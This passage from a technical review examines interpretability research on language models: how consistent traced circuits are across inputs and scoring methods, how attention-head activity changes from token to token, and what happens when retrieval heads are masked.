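This treats L as a straight line. If L happens to be flat near the clean prompt, the gradient is close to zero and the component gets a low score, even if the full swap would change the answer. EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over m points z₀, z₁, … on the straight line between the two prompts' token vectors:

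EAP-IG score = (a(x′) − a(x)) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(zₖ)/∂a

Relevance patching (RelP) scores a component by multiplying the change in its output by a modified gradient. Among other changes, RelP treats attention weights as constants when it calculates this gradient, so the score leaves out the component's effect on where later heads attend.

### How much of one input's circuit recurs in others

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used EAP-IG and RelP to trace a separate circuit for each of 1,000 inputs per task. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard science questions from the ARC benchmark. They studied five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. In their main results, an input's circuit Cᵢ is the 10% of heads and MLP blocks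 with the highest scores on that input.

They then built a consensus circuit S_P for each task from the components that appear in at least a share P of the inputs' circuits. Their measure of consistency is

Reuse@P = average over inputs of |S_P ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Reuse is the share of an input's circuit that also belongs to the consensus circuit. It is calculated like coverage, with inputs in place of decoding steps and the consensus circuit in place of the static list. When the consensus circuit included every component found in at least 50% of the inputs' circuits, median reuse over all models and tasks was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP. With EAP-IG, mean reuse was 60.8% when the threshold was 85%, and 38.5% when a component had to appear in every input's circuit.

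Consistency also depends on the size of the units. When Li and Subramani traced circuits of individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, median reuse at the 50% threshold was only about 4% with either method.

### What the reuse figures mean for heads

Li and Subramani report reuse only for heads and MLP blocks combined, which probably overstates reuse among heads. The problem is clearest in the two Gemma models, which each have 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. EAP-IG fills nearly all of the top 10%, or 24 components, with MLP blocks. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, the average circuit contains 23.7 MLP blocks and 0.3 heads. Even if each input's circuit were 24 MLP blocks picked at random from the 26, every block would appear in about 92% of circuits. All 26 would then pass the 50% threshold and reuse would be 100%, so high reuse in these models is almost no evidence that heads are reused.

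The other three models have more heads in their circuits, and the appendices give enough detail to calculate limits on reuse for heads alone. For addition in Llama-3.2-3B, an average circuit has 42 heads and all 28 MLP blocks. The consensus circuit at the 50% threshold has about 57 components, of which about 29 are heads. Those 29 heads can cover at most 69% of the 42 in an average circuit. Each of them also appears in at least half of the circuits, so they cover at least about 35% on average. A random list of 29 heads would cover about 4%. The same calculation for the other tasks and the other two models gives upper limits of roughly 69% to 87%.

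So a fixed list of heads captures a good part of what each input uses, but it misses at least 13% to 31% of the heads in an average circuit. A fixed list of heads looks worse at the strictest threshold, where reuse averages 38.5% over all models and tasks. In the addition example, the 28 MLP blocks alone make up slightly more than that, 40% of every circuit.

Components shared between tasks are also mostly MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the consensus circuits of all six tasks, and only three are heads. Head 10 in layer 4 mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, as many heads do when no other token is useful to them. Head 18 in layer 15 attends to the prompt's own text more than almost any other head in the model, and it favours digits in the addition task and names in IOI. Head 21 in layer 9 attends to both the start marker and the prompt, and in multiple-choice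 questions it tends to favour the answer labels. All three seem to have general roles that could be useful in many tasks.

Li and Subramani tested whether a task's circuit is specific to it by setting the circuit's components to zero. Under EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Under RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. These results would be expected if the two circuits share most of their MLP blocks. Heads appear mainly in the parts that tasks don't share, but these parts weren't very specific either. Addition was the exception. Removing the components exclusive to its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

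They also compared each circuit with a random control of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, drawn from the rest of the model. Removing the EAP-IG circuits usually did more damage, but some of these comparisons can't have been fair, because a circuit that contains all 28 MLP blocks leaves none for the control. The extra damage may come largely from the MLP blocks, so it isn't good evidence that the consensus heads matter.

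Changing the scoring method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. The two methods' component scores on the same input had an average rank correlation of only 0.36, so the methods disagree even before any averaging over inputs.

Li and Subramani traced a circuit for each IOI input in Gemma-2-2B. The circuits consist of features, which are patterns that a separately trained network extracts from the model's activations. Removing the 256 features common to at least half of the inputs left accuracy at 100%. Removing each input's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, a very large drop. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name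 differ between inputs. This is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because each input's top 10% contains at least 1,000 features, compared with 256 in the shared set.

### Noise in the scores

A component's score can vary because the component matters more on some inputs or because the estimate is inaccurate. To separate these causes, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effects of patching edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another, on each input in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's exact score across inputs was often close to half its mean. With EAP estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

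Exact patching has no approximation error, so variation in its scores reflects real differences in how the model responds to different pairs of prompts. The additional variation under EAP comes from the approximation. Some of the real variation may come from the corrupted prompts, since each input has its own. Patching the same input with several corrupted prompts would measure how much of it does.

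As with retrieval heads, averages over many inputs can be stable even when scores on single inputs vary this much. The circuit can still change between samples of inputs if many edges have average scores close to the cutoff.

Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement, repeated the whole procedure each time, and found that the EAP-IG circuits changed. Across three tasks and three models, the average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561, which for circuits of equal size means that they share about 72% of their edges. Changing the settings could alter the circuits more. On a year-comparison task with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086.

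Some of these circuits reproduce the model's behaviour poorly, though. On IOI in the same model, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on 69% to 82% of inputs. Differences between circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour are weak evidence that the model's own computation is unstable.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute part of the instability to the way EAP-IG weights its gradients. EAP-IG gives every point on the line between the prompts the same weight, although the component's output may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by the change in that step:

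CEAP score = Σₖ ∂L(zₖ)/∂a · (a(zₖ₊₁) − a(zₖ))

Suppose a component's output rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. CEAP gives 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.8. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient of 1, which gives 1, although most of the change happened while the gradient was high.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher prove that when several components contribute separate terms to a sum, CEAP ranks them in the same order as exact patching, while EAP-IG may not. This is because multiplying the gradient by the change at each very small step, then adding up the results, gives the full change in each term, which is also what patching measures. Real models combine components in more complicated ways, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that CEAP ranks their components correctly.

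They tested the method on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from datasets of about 10,000. Circuits found with CEAP overlapped across samples more than, or about as much as, those found with EAP-IG. Some of the instability under resampling therefore came from the estimator. They ran this test separately for each prompt template because templates were another source of variation.

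### Different circuits for different kinds of prompt

Wu, Tonin and Cevher also traced a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that used various templates for the same task. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. Random noise can't easily explain the low overlap between groups, because it would have reduced the overlap within them as well. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and the year-comparison task, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

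They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because the number of templates is unlimited. That goes further than the evidence. If many templates share two circuits, a moderate number of circuits might cover most of the templates people use. But a circuit from the wrong group can be misleading. In one case, they used a circuit found on one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, and the model shifted towards singular verbs instead.

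Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found similar groups without patching. Their method starts from the components that directly promote the answer and works backwards to find the signals that made each head attend where it did. In GPT-2 small, IOI circuits split by whether the right name came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, they split more by surface wording.

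However, different circuits can use the same heads. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small moves the right name to the output in both groups of prompts, but it finds the name differently in each. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and head 9 uses that mark to find it. When the right name comes first, head 9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A list of heads for IOI would be right to include this head for both groups, even though its connections differ. Low overlap between the circuits' edges is therefore weaker evidence against a fixed list of heads than it may seem.

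An arithmetic study gives more direct evidence that the heads themselves change. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, used activation patching on every head of Gemma-2-2b while it solved addition problems. They divided the problems into 64 classes by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, averaged each head's effect over 1,000 prompt pairs per class, and compared the pattern of effects between classes.

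For addition problems whose two numbers had the same length, the model relied strongly on heads 2 and 4 in layer 12 and head 7 in layer 17. When only the second number had a single digit, the important heads included 5 and 6 in layer 5, and 3 and 7 in layer 14. For the remaining problems, the model used a more diffuse mix of heads. A few heads in the first and last layers mattered in every class of problem. Calibrating on one class would therefore have missed heads that matter for another.

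Sun and colleagues interpret this as the model switching between algorithms. Difficulty could explain some of it, because the model's accuracy falls as the numbers get longer, and patching a head can't restore much probability to an answer the model rarely gets right. Their averages also don't show how much the heads vary between problems of the same class.

It is hard to tell from overlap alone whether a circuit will work on another kind of prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested this with EAP-IG on 136 pairs of dataset variants that shared a task but differed in something else, such as its complexity. Circuits from one variant often failed on the other. The median Jaccard index of the strongest edges was about 0.5 regardless of the outcome, at 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in one direction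 and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both.

### Several working circuits for one task

Two circuits can also differ because the model can perform the task with more than one set of connections. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit in GPT-2 small, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. On IOI, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that shared only 96, a Jaccard index of 0.041. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit still ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt.

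Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. It is tiny, but about twice the roughly 46 edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. Even with so few shared edges, the two circuits could run through most of the same components, because each has more than 1,100 edges and GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

They then found and compared 20 circuits for IOI. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all of them. They see this as evidence against a common core, but accuracy was above 90% with those 11 edges alone, and 86.7% with just three of them. These three form a path from the input through the first MLP block and then head 7 in layer 10 to the output.

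This path feeds only the head's values, so the head's attention can't depend on the words in the prompt. It may do little more than distinguish a name that occurs twice from one that occurs once. That is enough to get the right answer in IOI, but the full model may do it differently. A circuit that works with the rest of the model turned off shows what the model's parts can do, which may differ from what they do on a normal run.

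When Chen and colleagues removed all three edges from circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, about the level of guessing between two names. New searches that excluded the three edges found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But when they searched separately for prompts with the right name first and prompts with it second, they found working circuits without those edges. The three edges seem hard to replace only when one circuit has to handle both kinds of prompt. This fits the finding that GPT-2 small handles the two kinds differently.

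### Telling real differences from noise

If circuits from two kinds of input differ, the cause might be the estimator, interchangeable connections, or a real change in how the model does the task. Comparing one circuit of each kind can't distinguish these causes, but a design used by Bayat Makou and colleagues can. They gave five Pythia models a copying task, in which the model has to continue a repeated sequence of words. They divided the words into four bands by how common they are in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each condition, they drew three separate sets of words and extracted a circuit from each model on each set, for a total of 75 circuits.

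The overlap between circuits from the same word-frequency band shows how much circuits vary when the kind of input stays the same. Word frequency can account only for any further drop in overlap between circuits from different bands. Testing each circuit on the other bands then shows whether the difference affects performance.

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Rarer-word circuits on commoner words | Commoner-word circuits on rarer words |
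|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the same word-frequency band had an average similarity index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The difference of 0.019 is statistically reliable but very small, so nearly all the disagreement between bands would have appeared without any change in word frequency. The low index across bands is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

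The edges found for only one band were also mostly noise. When extraction was repeated, 1% to 2% of them reappeared consistently, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges common to all conditions. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges specific to one band to the common ones, accuracy on other bands improved 81% to 97% as much as it did on the band those edges came from. Edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all models except the smallest.

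Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ in structure but perform the same computation. The last column of the table gives some reason for caution, because circuits from more common words got only 71.7% of rarer-word prompts right in Pythia-1.4B, while the full model got at least 92.9%. They attribute the gap to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. That may be right, but a circuit calibrated only on common words would still work much less well on rare ones.

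A method that finds no difference might be unable to detect one, so they also ran a positive control. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit method detected the difference in both structure and performance.

This design compares circuits averaged over about 1,000 examples each. To apply it to attention heads on single inputs, researchers would have to patch the heads exactly, repeat the measurement with several corrupted prompts per input, and check whether the heads found on one input also work for another. None of these studies does all three. The evidence for real variation between individual inputs is therefore strongest for edges, where researchers have measured it with exact patching. For heads, the clearest differences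 are between averages for whole classes of problem.

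## Head activity measured token by token

To see whether the active heads change while a model is writing, researchers have to score them at every decoding step, because averages over inputs treat each answer as a single event. Lin and colleagues did this for retrieval heads in five models and concluded that the active heads change constantly and that even a long static list leaves most of them out. The first claim holds up reasonably well, but the second is inconsistent with their own numbers. In *PeekKV*, Go and Park (2026) used a different score and found much more stability, but only when they skipped tokens such as punctuation and programming keywords.

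### Counting the active heads at each step

The usual needle sentences have been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them. Lin and colleagues therefore hid the sentence "The magic word is" followed by a UUID, a random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits and four hyphens, and asked for the magic word. A model can't guess the digits, so it has to copy them from the prompt.

A head counts as active at a step if it copies the token that the model is producing.

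| Model | Active heads per step (mean ± standard deviation) | Distinct heads active at least once | Jaccard index with static top 20 | Jaccard index between adjacent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.97 ± 7.69 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.69 ± 6.18 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.18 ± 10.43 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.20 ± 5.49 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
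| Phi-4-mini | 6.13 ± 7.09 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about 13 heads are active at each step, but nearly a quarter of the model's heads are active at some point. Lin and colleagues also plot heads switching on and off during one answer, but they plot only the ten heads whose scores varied most, so the plot doesn't show how a typical retrieval head behaves.

The score can also count a head as active by coincidence, because it checks only that the attended token matches the output token, not that it is the right occurrence. A head that always attends to the first hyphen in the identifier would count as active whenever the model writes a hyphen as a separate token, although it reads the right position only once. Repeated hexadecimal digits can cause the same error. Some of the heads that are active only occasionally may have been counted by coincidence, and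 Lin and colleagues don't estimate how many.

### How many active heads a static list contains

The Jaccard index with the static top 20 ranges from 0.18 to 0.46. Lin and colleagues read this as poor agreement, but idle heads on the list lower the index. If A heads are active, a list of k heads that includes all of them scores only A/k. With a list of 20, the maximum is 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.31 for Phi-4-mini.

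The five models rank in the same order by this index as by their average number of active heads. We therefore can't conclude from their indexes (0.18 for Phi-4-mini and 0.46 for Qwen3-8B) that a static list suits Phi-4-mini worse than it suits Qwen3-8B.

We can convert the index into an estimate of coverage. If J is the index, then

number of active heads on the list = J × (A + k) / (1 + J)

For Llama-3.1-8B and the top 20, this gives 0.3512 × 32.97 / 1.3512, or about 8.6 heads. Dividing by 12.97 gives a coverage of 66%. The same calculation gives the following estimates for the other lists and models.

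| Model | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Lower bound for top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 84% | 96% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 80% | 91% | 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | 73% | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | 66% | 90% | 99% | 99% |

These are calculations from published averages, not measurements. They treat every step as having the average number of active heads, so the figures for the top 20 could be off by a good deal. The lower bound, k × J / A, doesn't need that assumption but requires both averages to cover the same steps. For the top 20, this bound is much weaker, between 46% and 67%.

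The averages very probably cover the same steps. With a list of 100, the highest possible index for Llama-3.2-3B is 0.0969, and the reported value is 0.0964. The two values are 0.0620 and 0.0612 for Llama-2-13B, and 0.0613 and 0.0606 for Phi-4-mini. Three matches this close would be unlikely if the averages came from different data.

Lin and colleagues argue from the lower index for longer lists that the active heads are not rotating within a somewhat larger fixed pool. But with a pool of 100 heads, they appear to be doing almost exactly that. The top 100 contains at least 95% of the active heads in four of the five models, and about 90% in Qwen3-8B. The argument is stronger for short lists, since the top 20 misses roughly 27% to 37% of the active heads. A list of 100, however, includes between 6% and 15% of all the heads in these models.

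How much the high coverage tells us about static selection depends on which inputs were used to rank the static heads. The paper describes these heads as the ones that retrieve most often on average, but doesn't report which inputs it averaged over. If the heads were ranked on ordinary needle sentences, the list generalized well, because it still contained nearly all the heads that copy random identifiers. If they were ranked on the same identifier runs, the list was fitted to the activity it was then compared with. High coverage would still mean that the activity is concentrated in 100 heads, but a researcher who calibrated on other text might not find those 100.

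### Rarely active heads and the entropy measure

The count of 238 distinct heads in Llama-3.1-8B seems compatible with a pool of 100. At least 138 of those heads are outside the static top 100, but together they account for at most 5% of the activity, or about one step in 225 per head on average. A head that matches once by accident also adds as much to the count as one that is constantly active, and the count can only rise as the model produces more text.

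Lin and colleagues use entropy to measure how widely the activity is spread:

S = −Σ pₕ ln pₕ

They define pₕ as the probability that head h is active across all steps, and compare the entropy of pₕ with ln 20 ≈ 3.00, the entropy of activity spread evenly over 20 heads. All five models have higher entropy than this, which they take to mean that activity is spread over significantly more than 20 heads.

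This comparison only makes sense if the pₕ add up to 1. If pₕ is the share of steps at which a head is active, the values for Llama-3.1-8B add up to about 13. Twenty heads active at every step would then have an entropy of 0, so ln 20 would be the wrong baseline. Lin and colleagues don't mention normalising the values, although their baseline uses normalised ones.

If pₕ was normalised to be head h's share of all the activity, then e^S is the number of equally active heads that would have the same entropy S. This effective number of heads is 45 for Llama-3.1-8B, 20 for Llama-3.2-3B, 61 for Qwen3-8B, 35 for Phi-4-mini and 134 for Llama-2-13B. The entropy for Llama-3.2-3B is barely above the baseline, at 3.008 against 2.996.

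The reported entropy for Llama-2-13B, 4.90, is too high to fit the model's other figures. At least 67% of its activity is in the top 20 heads, 90% in the top 50 and 98.7% in the top 100, and only 172 heads are ever active. The highest entropy possible under these conditions is about 4.06, or 58 effective heads, so the reported value is either wrong or comes from different data. The other four entropy values are compatible with the coverage figures.

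Entropy and the number of distinct heads don't measure change over time, since shuffling the steps would leave both the same. Both would also be high if the model kept the same heads throughout each prompt and changed them only between prompts, which would support selecting heads per input rather than per step.

### Turnover between neighbouring tokens

The Jaccard index between adjacent steps measures change within an output. If two steps have the same number of active heads, an index of J means that they share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of them. The reported values correspond to 44% in Llama-3.1-8B, 48% in Llama-3.2-3B, 54% in Qwen3-8B, 66% in Llama-2-13B and 67% in Phi-4-mini. These fractions are far above the roughly 1% expected for two random sets of 13 heads out of 1,024, but about a third to just over half of the active heads still change from one step to the next.

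Some of that turnover may come from changes in how many heads are active rather than which ones. Suppose a model alternates between 5 and 21 active heads, and the 5 are always among the 21. The average is 13, the standard deviation is 8 and the adjacent index is 5/21, or 0.24. These values are all close to those for Llama-3.1-8B, yet in this example no head replaces another. Real steps won't alternate so neatly, but with standard deviations this large the effect can't be negligible.

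The two models with the lowest agreement with their static lists, Llama-2-13B and Phi-4-mini, have the steadiest sets of active heads from one token to the next. We would expect this if the static index mostly reflects the number of active heads. The figures for adjacent tokens also depend on how Lin and colleagues treated steps with no active heads, which are probably common in Phi-4-mini, where the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Counting two empty sets as identical would raise the average.

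The static top 20 usually predicts a step's active heads better than the previous step's active heads do. In Llama-3.1-8B, the list contains an estimated 66% of a step's active heads, while about 44% were also active one token earlier. The list contains a larger share in every model except Phi-4-mini, where the two shares are about equal. This is partly because the list is longer, but in Qwen3-8B, where the previous step has as many active heads as the list, the list still contains 63%, compared with 54% for the previous step.

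Steps may also share heads because some heads are active very often. The top 20 heads in Llama-3.1-8B are active at about 43% of steps on average. A head that switched on at random with that probability would be active at both of two neighbouring steps 18% of the time, so 20 such heads would contribute 3.7 shared heads. Adding the rest of the top 100 brings the total to at least 3.9. Neighbouring steps actually share roughly 5.7 heads, so the heads' average rates could explain perhaps two thirds of the overlap. If that estimate is right, knowing which heads copied the last token provides only moderately more information than knowing which heads copy often.

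Copying an identifier is an unusual task, so Lin and colleagues also studied HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts. An answer here need not repeat a word from the prompt. They therefore scored a head at each step by

score = attention to the supporting facts / attention to the whole context

The denominator excludes the first tokens, which attract attention regardless of content, and the most recent ones. A head counts as active when this share exceeds a threshold. Different heads again attended to the evidence at different stages of the answer, but this result comes from another plot of the ten most variable heads. The paper doesn't report counts or overlaps for HotpotQA comparable to those for the needle test, so readers can't calculate how much a static list covers.

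### Comparing one token with the whole output

Go and Park approached the problem from cache compression, where a system has to decide early which heads will need their full memory. They asked how well a head's attention at one moment predicts its attention over the whole output. Their score is the largest weight that a head puts on any single position in the prompt:

score(h) = maxⱼ aⱼ

They leave out the first few tokens, for the same reason as Lin and colleagues, and the last eight, which their method always keeps. A head doesn't have to copy anything to score high. When a model is summarising a report, for example, a head that attends sharply to one sentence gets a high score even if the next word of the summary appears nowhere in the report.

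For each input, Go and Park added up each head's scores over the entire output and ranked the heads by total. They then compared this ranking with rankings from single tokens. The ranking at the last prompt token had an average rank correlation of 0.58 with the full-output ranking. One forward pass later, when the model processed its own first output token, the correlation was 0.77.

HeadKV and AdaKV are two existing methods for deciding which heads get more memory. HeadKV uses a static ranking from an earlier calibration, while AdaKV adapts to each prompt based on attention during prefill. In one comparison, the static ranking was closer to the reference in ten of twelve task categories. Per-input selection can therefore do worse than static selection if it relies on attention from the wrong moment.

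Go and Park interpret the jump from 0.58 to 0.77 as a shift in the active heads between prefill and decoding. However, they label each forward pass by its input token, while Lin and colleagues label it by its output token. The pass at the last prompt token produces the first output token, so Lin and colleagues would count it as the first decoding step and place the shift between the first and second output tokens.

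The kind of token at the end of the prompt may also matter more than the boundary between the two stages. Go and Park tested two chat models, whose prompts normally end with a marker that introduces the reply. This marker carries no content, and Go and Park found that tokens like it give poor rankings during decoding too.

### Format and content tokens

Their evidence for this comes mainly from HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which the model completes a Python function. Here the ranking at the first output token had a correlation of only 0.41 with the reference, lower than the average for the last prompt token. The first few output tokens were mostly layout and syntax. When Go and Park instead used the first token with actual content, the correlation rose to 0.77.

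One problem asks for a function that returns the largest element of a list. An answer might look like this:

```python
def max_element(l: list):
    return max(l)
```

A chat model usually starts with a line that opens a code block and names the language. That line and the keyword `def` are format. The function name, `max_element`, is content, so Go and Park would take the ranking at its first token. After that, the parentheses, the colons and `return` are format, while `l`, `list` and `max` are content.

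They use a parser instead of a word list to separate format from content. In code, it marks keywords, operators and delimiters as format, and leaves names, numbers, strings and comments as content. In ordinary text, only articles, punctuation, spacing and layout marks count as format. A token counts as content if it contains at least one letter or digit not marked as format. If no content token appears within 32 tokens, their method uses the first output token instead.

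On HumanEval, four or five format tokens typically come before the first content token. On two long-context benchmarks, RULER and LongBench, there is usually at most one. There, the first output token predicted the reference ranking almost as well as the first content token. So the distinction between format and content tokens matters mostly for code, at least at the start of an output.

The difference in labelling also matters here. When the model reads `def`, it produces the start of the function name, which it can copy from the prompt. Go and Park treat this pass as format because of the input token, whereas Lin and colleagues would look at the output token and might well find retrieval heads at work. A low correlation at a format token therefore means only that the heads with sharp attention there are a poor sample of those with sharp attention over the whole answer. The model may still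 be doing more than handling syntax at that point.

Sorting tokens by kind also makes sense for causal measurements. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* patches heads at successive positions in a model's written reasoning, on the grounds that patching at a single position misses effects spread over many tokens, and groups the effects by part of speech.

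### Whether successive content tokens use the same heads

Go and Park conclude that the active heads stay stable across content tokens, but their correlations don't establish this. The correlations compare one token with a total over the whole output, and never compare successive content tokens with each other.

A simple model shows how the two are related. Suppose that an output has T tokens, that the heads' scores vary equally at each one, and that the scores at any two tokens have a correlation of r. The correlation between the first token and the total is then

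√((1 + (T − 1)r) / T)

The total includes the first token, so some correlation between them is automatic. If head activity at the two tokens in an answer is uncorrelated (r = 0), activity at the first token still has a correlation of 0.71 with the total. With five uncorrelated tokens, the correlation is 0.45. Go and Park avoided benchmarks with answers of only one or two tokens for a related reason, but some of the effect remains in slightly longer answers.

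In a long output, the formula approaches √r, so a correlation of 0.77 with the total corresponds to about 0.59 between two individual tokens. This suggests that content tokens have a good deal in common, but the top heads could still change a lot from one token to the next. If the scores of 1,024 heads followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.59 between two tokens, only about a fifth of the top 13 heads at one token would be in the top 13 at the other. Real attention scores are more skewed, so the actual fraction could be quite different.

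Adjacent steps in Llama-3.1-8B shared roughly 44% of their active heads in the needle test. A ranking of all the heads can be fairly steady while the few at the top keep changing places, so Lin and colleagues' description of retrieval heads as highly dynamic doesn't contradict Go and Park's description of head activity as stable.

The scoring methods also contribute to the difference. Lin and colleagues give a head a score of 1 or 0, so a tiny change in attention can change its score from 1 to 0 if two positions have nearly equal weights. The same change hardly affects Go and Park's score, which uses the size of the largest weight and ignores its position. A head could therefore attend to completely different parts of the prompt at consecutive tokens and still have the same score.

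The texts differ as well. Nearly every token in a random identifier contains a digit or a letter, so Go and Park's rules would count it as content. The only format tokens are hyphens that are separate tokens. Each hyphen affects the comparisons with the tokens before and after it, so hyphens could explain some of the turnover Lin and colleagues found, but probably not most of it. Their result is therefore evidence against the idea that head activity fluctuates mainly at format tokens, at least for copying.

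A more direct test would be easy. Go and Park have scores for every head at every token, so they could compare the scores at successive content tokens, and do the same for Lin and colleagues' copying score on the same outputs. Until someone does, we can say only that one content token gives a good ranking of the heads for the whole answer, which is a weaker claim than stability from token to token.

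### Heads that change what they read

A head can also stay active while its attention moves to different parts of the prompt. *FlexiCache* (Takbir, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) measured this in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 256 groups of four attention heads, each group sharing the same stored keys and values. The system divides the stored tokens into blocks called pages. At each step, Takbir and colleagues recorded the K pages that mattered most to each group, then compared them with those from later steps within windows of 16 steps.

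Some overlap happens by chance, especially when K is a large part of the N available pages. They corrected for this with

corrected overlap = (shared pages / K − K/N) / (1 − K/N)

and set negative values to zero. If a group keeps 10 of 100 pages and shares 5.5 of them on average between two steps, the raw overlap is 0.55 and the corrected one is 0.5. A value of 1 means that the group attends to the same pages throughout.

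Some groups kept nearly the same pages from step to step, while others changed them constantly. Takbir and colleagues called the least stable quarter of the groups unstable and repeated the selection on eight tasks, such as summarising hotel reviews and answering questions about contracts. Any two tasks shared between 67% and 92% of their 64 unstable groups, compared with 25% expected by chance. Their reported average of 83% seems to include each task's perfect match with itself. Without those matches, the average is about 80%.

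So a single calibration can identify most of the heads whose attention moves around a lot. It can't predict where they will attend next, or whether a usually stable head will shift on a particular output. Using a threshold of 0.5 on the same corrected measure, *WakeKV* (2026) found that only 2% to 9% of heads were unstable throughout, but 63% to 85% had at least one shift in which their typical overlap fell below the threshold. These percentages are compatible with the quarter that Takbir and colleagues labelled unstable, because that quarter is a fixed share of the groups and would be the same size even if every head were steady.

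*HeteroCache* (2026) compares each decoding step with the prefill stage, which shows whether a head gradually drifts away from the text it first attended to. For two heads, it measures how many of each head's roughly one thousand most attended prompt tokens remain the same over 100 output tokens. One head keeps attending to the same text, while the other drifts away from it. The paper chose these heads as clear examples of each pattern, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

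A retrieval head that copies an entire identifier has to attend to a new token at every step, so the more consistently it is active, the more its attention moves, although it may stay within one or two pages. A head can therefore belong on a static list of retrieval heads even if no fixed selection of prompt tokens would be enough for it.

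## Removing per-step heads compared with removing a fixed set

A head can be active without being needed, so ablation is a better test of how much a model depends on its heads than counting the active ones. Wu and colleagues masked fixed sets of retrieval heads in their original paper, and Lin and colleagues later masked a new set at every decoding step. Masking the per-step sets did far more damage than masking a fixed set of about the same size. Lin and colleagues concluded that the heads active at a step are irreplaceable, but the comparison was too uneven to support that conclusion.

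### Masking a fixed set

Wu and colleagues ranked heads by retrieval score, then masked more and more of them while testing the models on needles they hadn't used for the ranking. With the top 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Masking random heads from outside the list had a much smaller effect.

The answers got worse in stages. When only the strongest heads were removed, roughly those with scores above 0.4, the model left out details, such as mentioning the sandwich but not Dolores Park. With more heads removed, it made up an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu and colleagues took this to mean that each head carries part of the needle and that the heads partly compensate for one another.

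Masking retrieval heads, which were calibrated on three needles, also affected other tasks. It lowered the F1 score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1% and hurt step-by-step reasoning, but hardly affected answers that the model gave directly from memory.

Later studies repeated the test on other models. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that masking the retrieval heads of OLMo-2 eliminated its recall of the needle. In Qwen2.5, masking 58 retrieval heads lowered recall only from 1.00 to 0.58. Masking the same number of random heads had no effect in either model.

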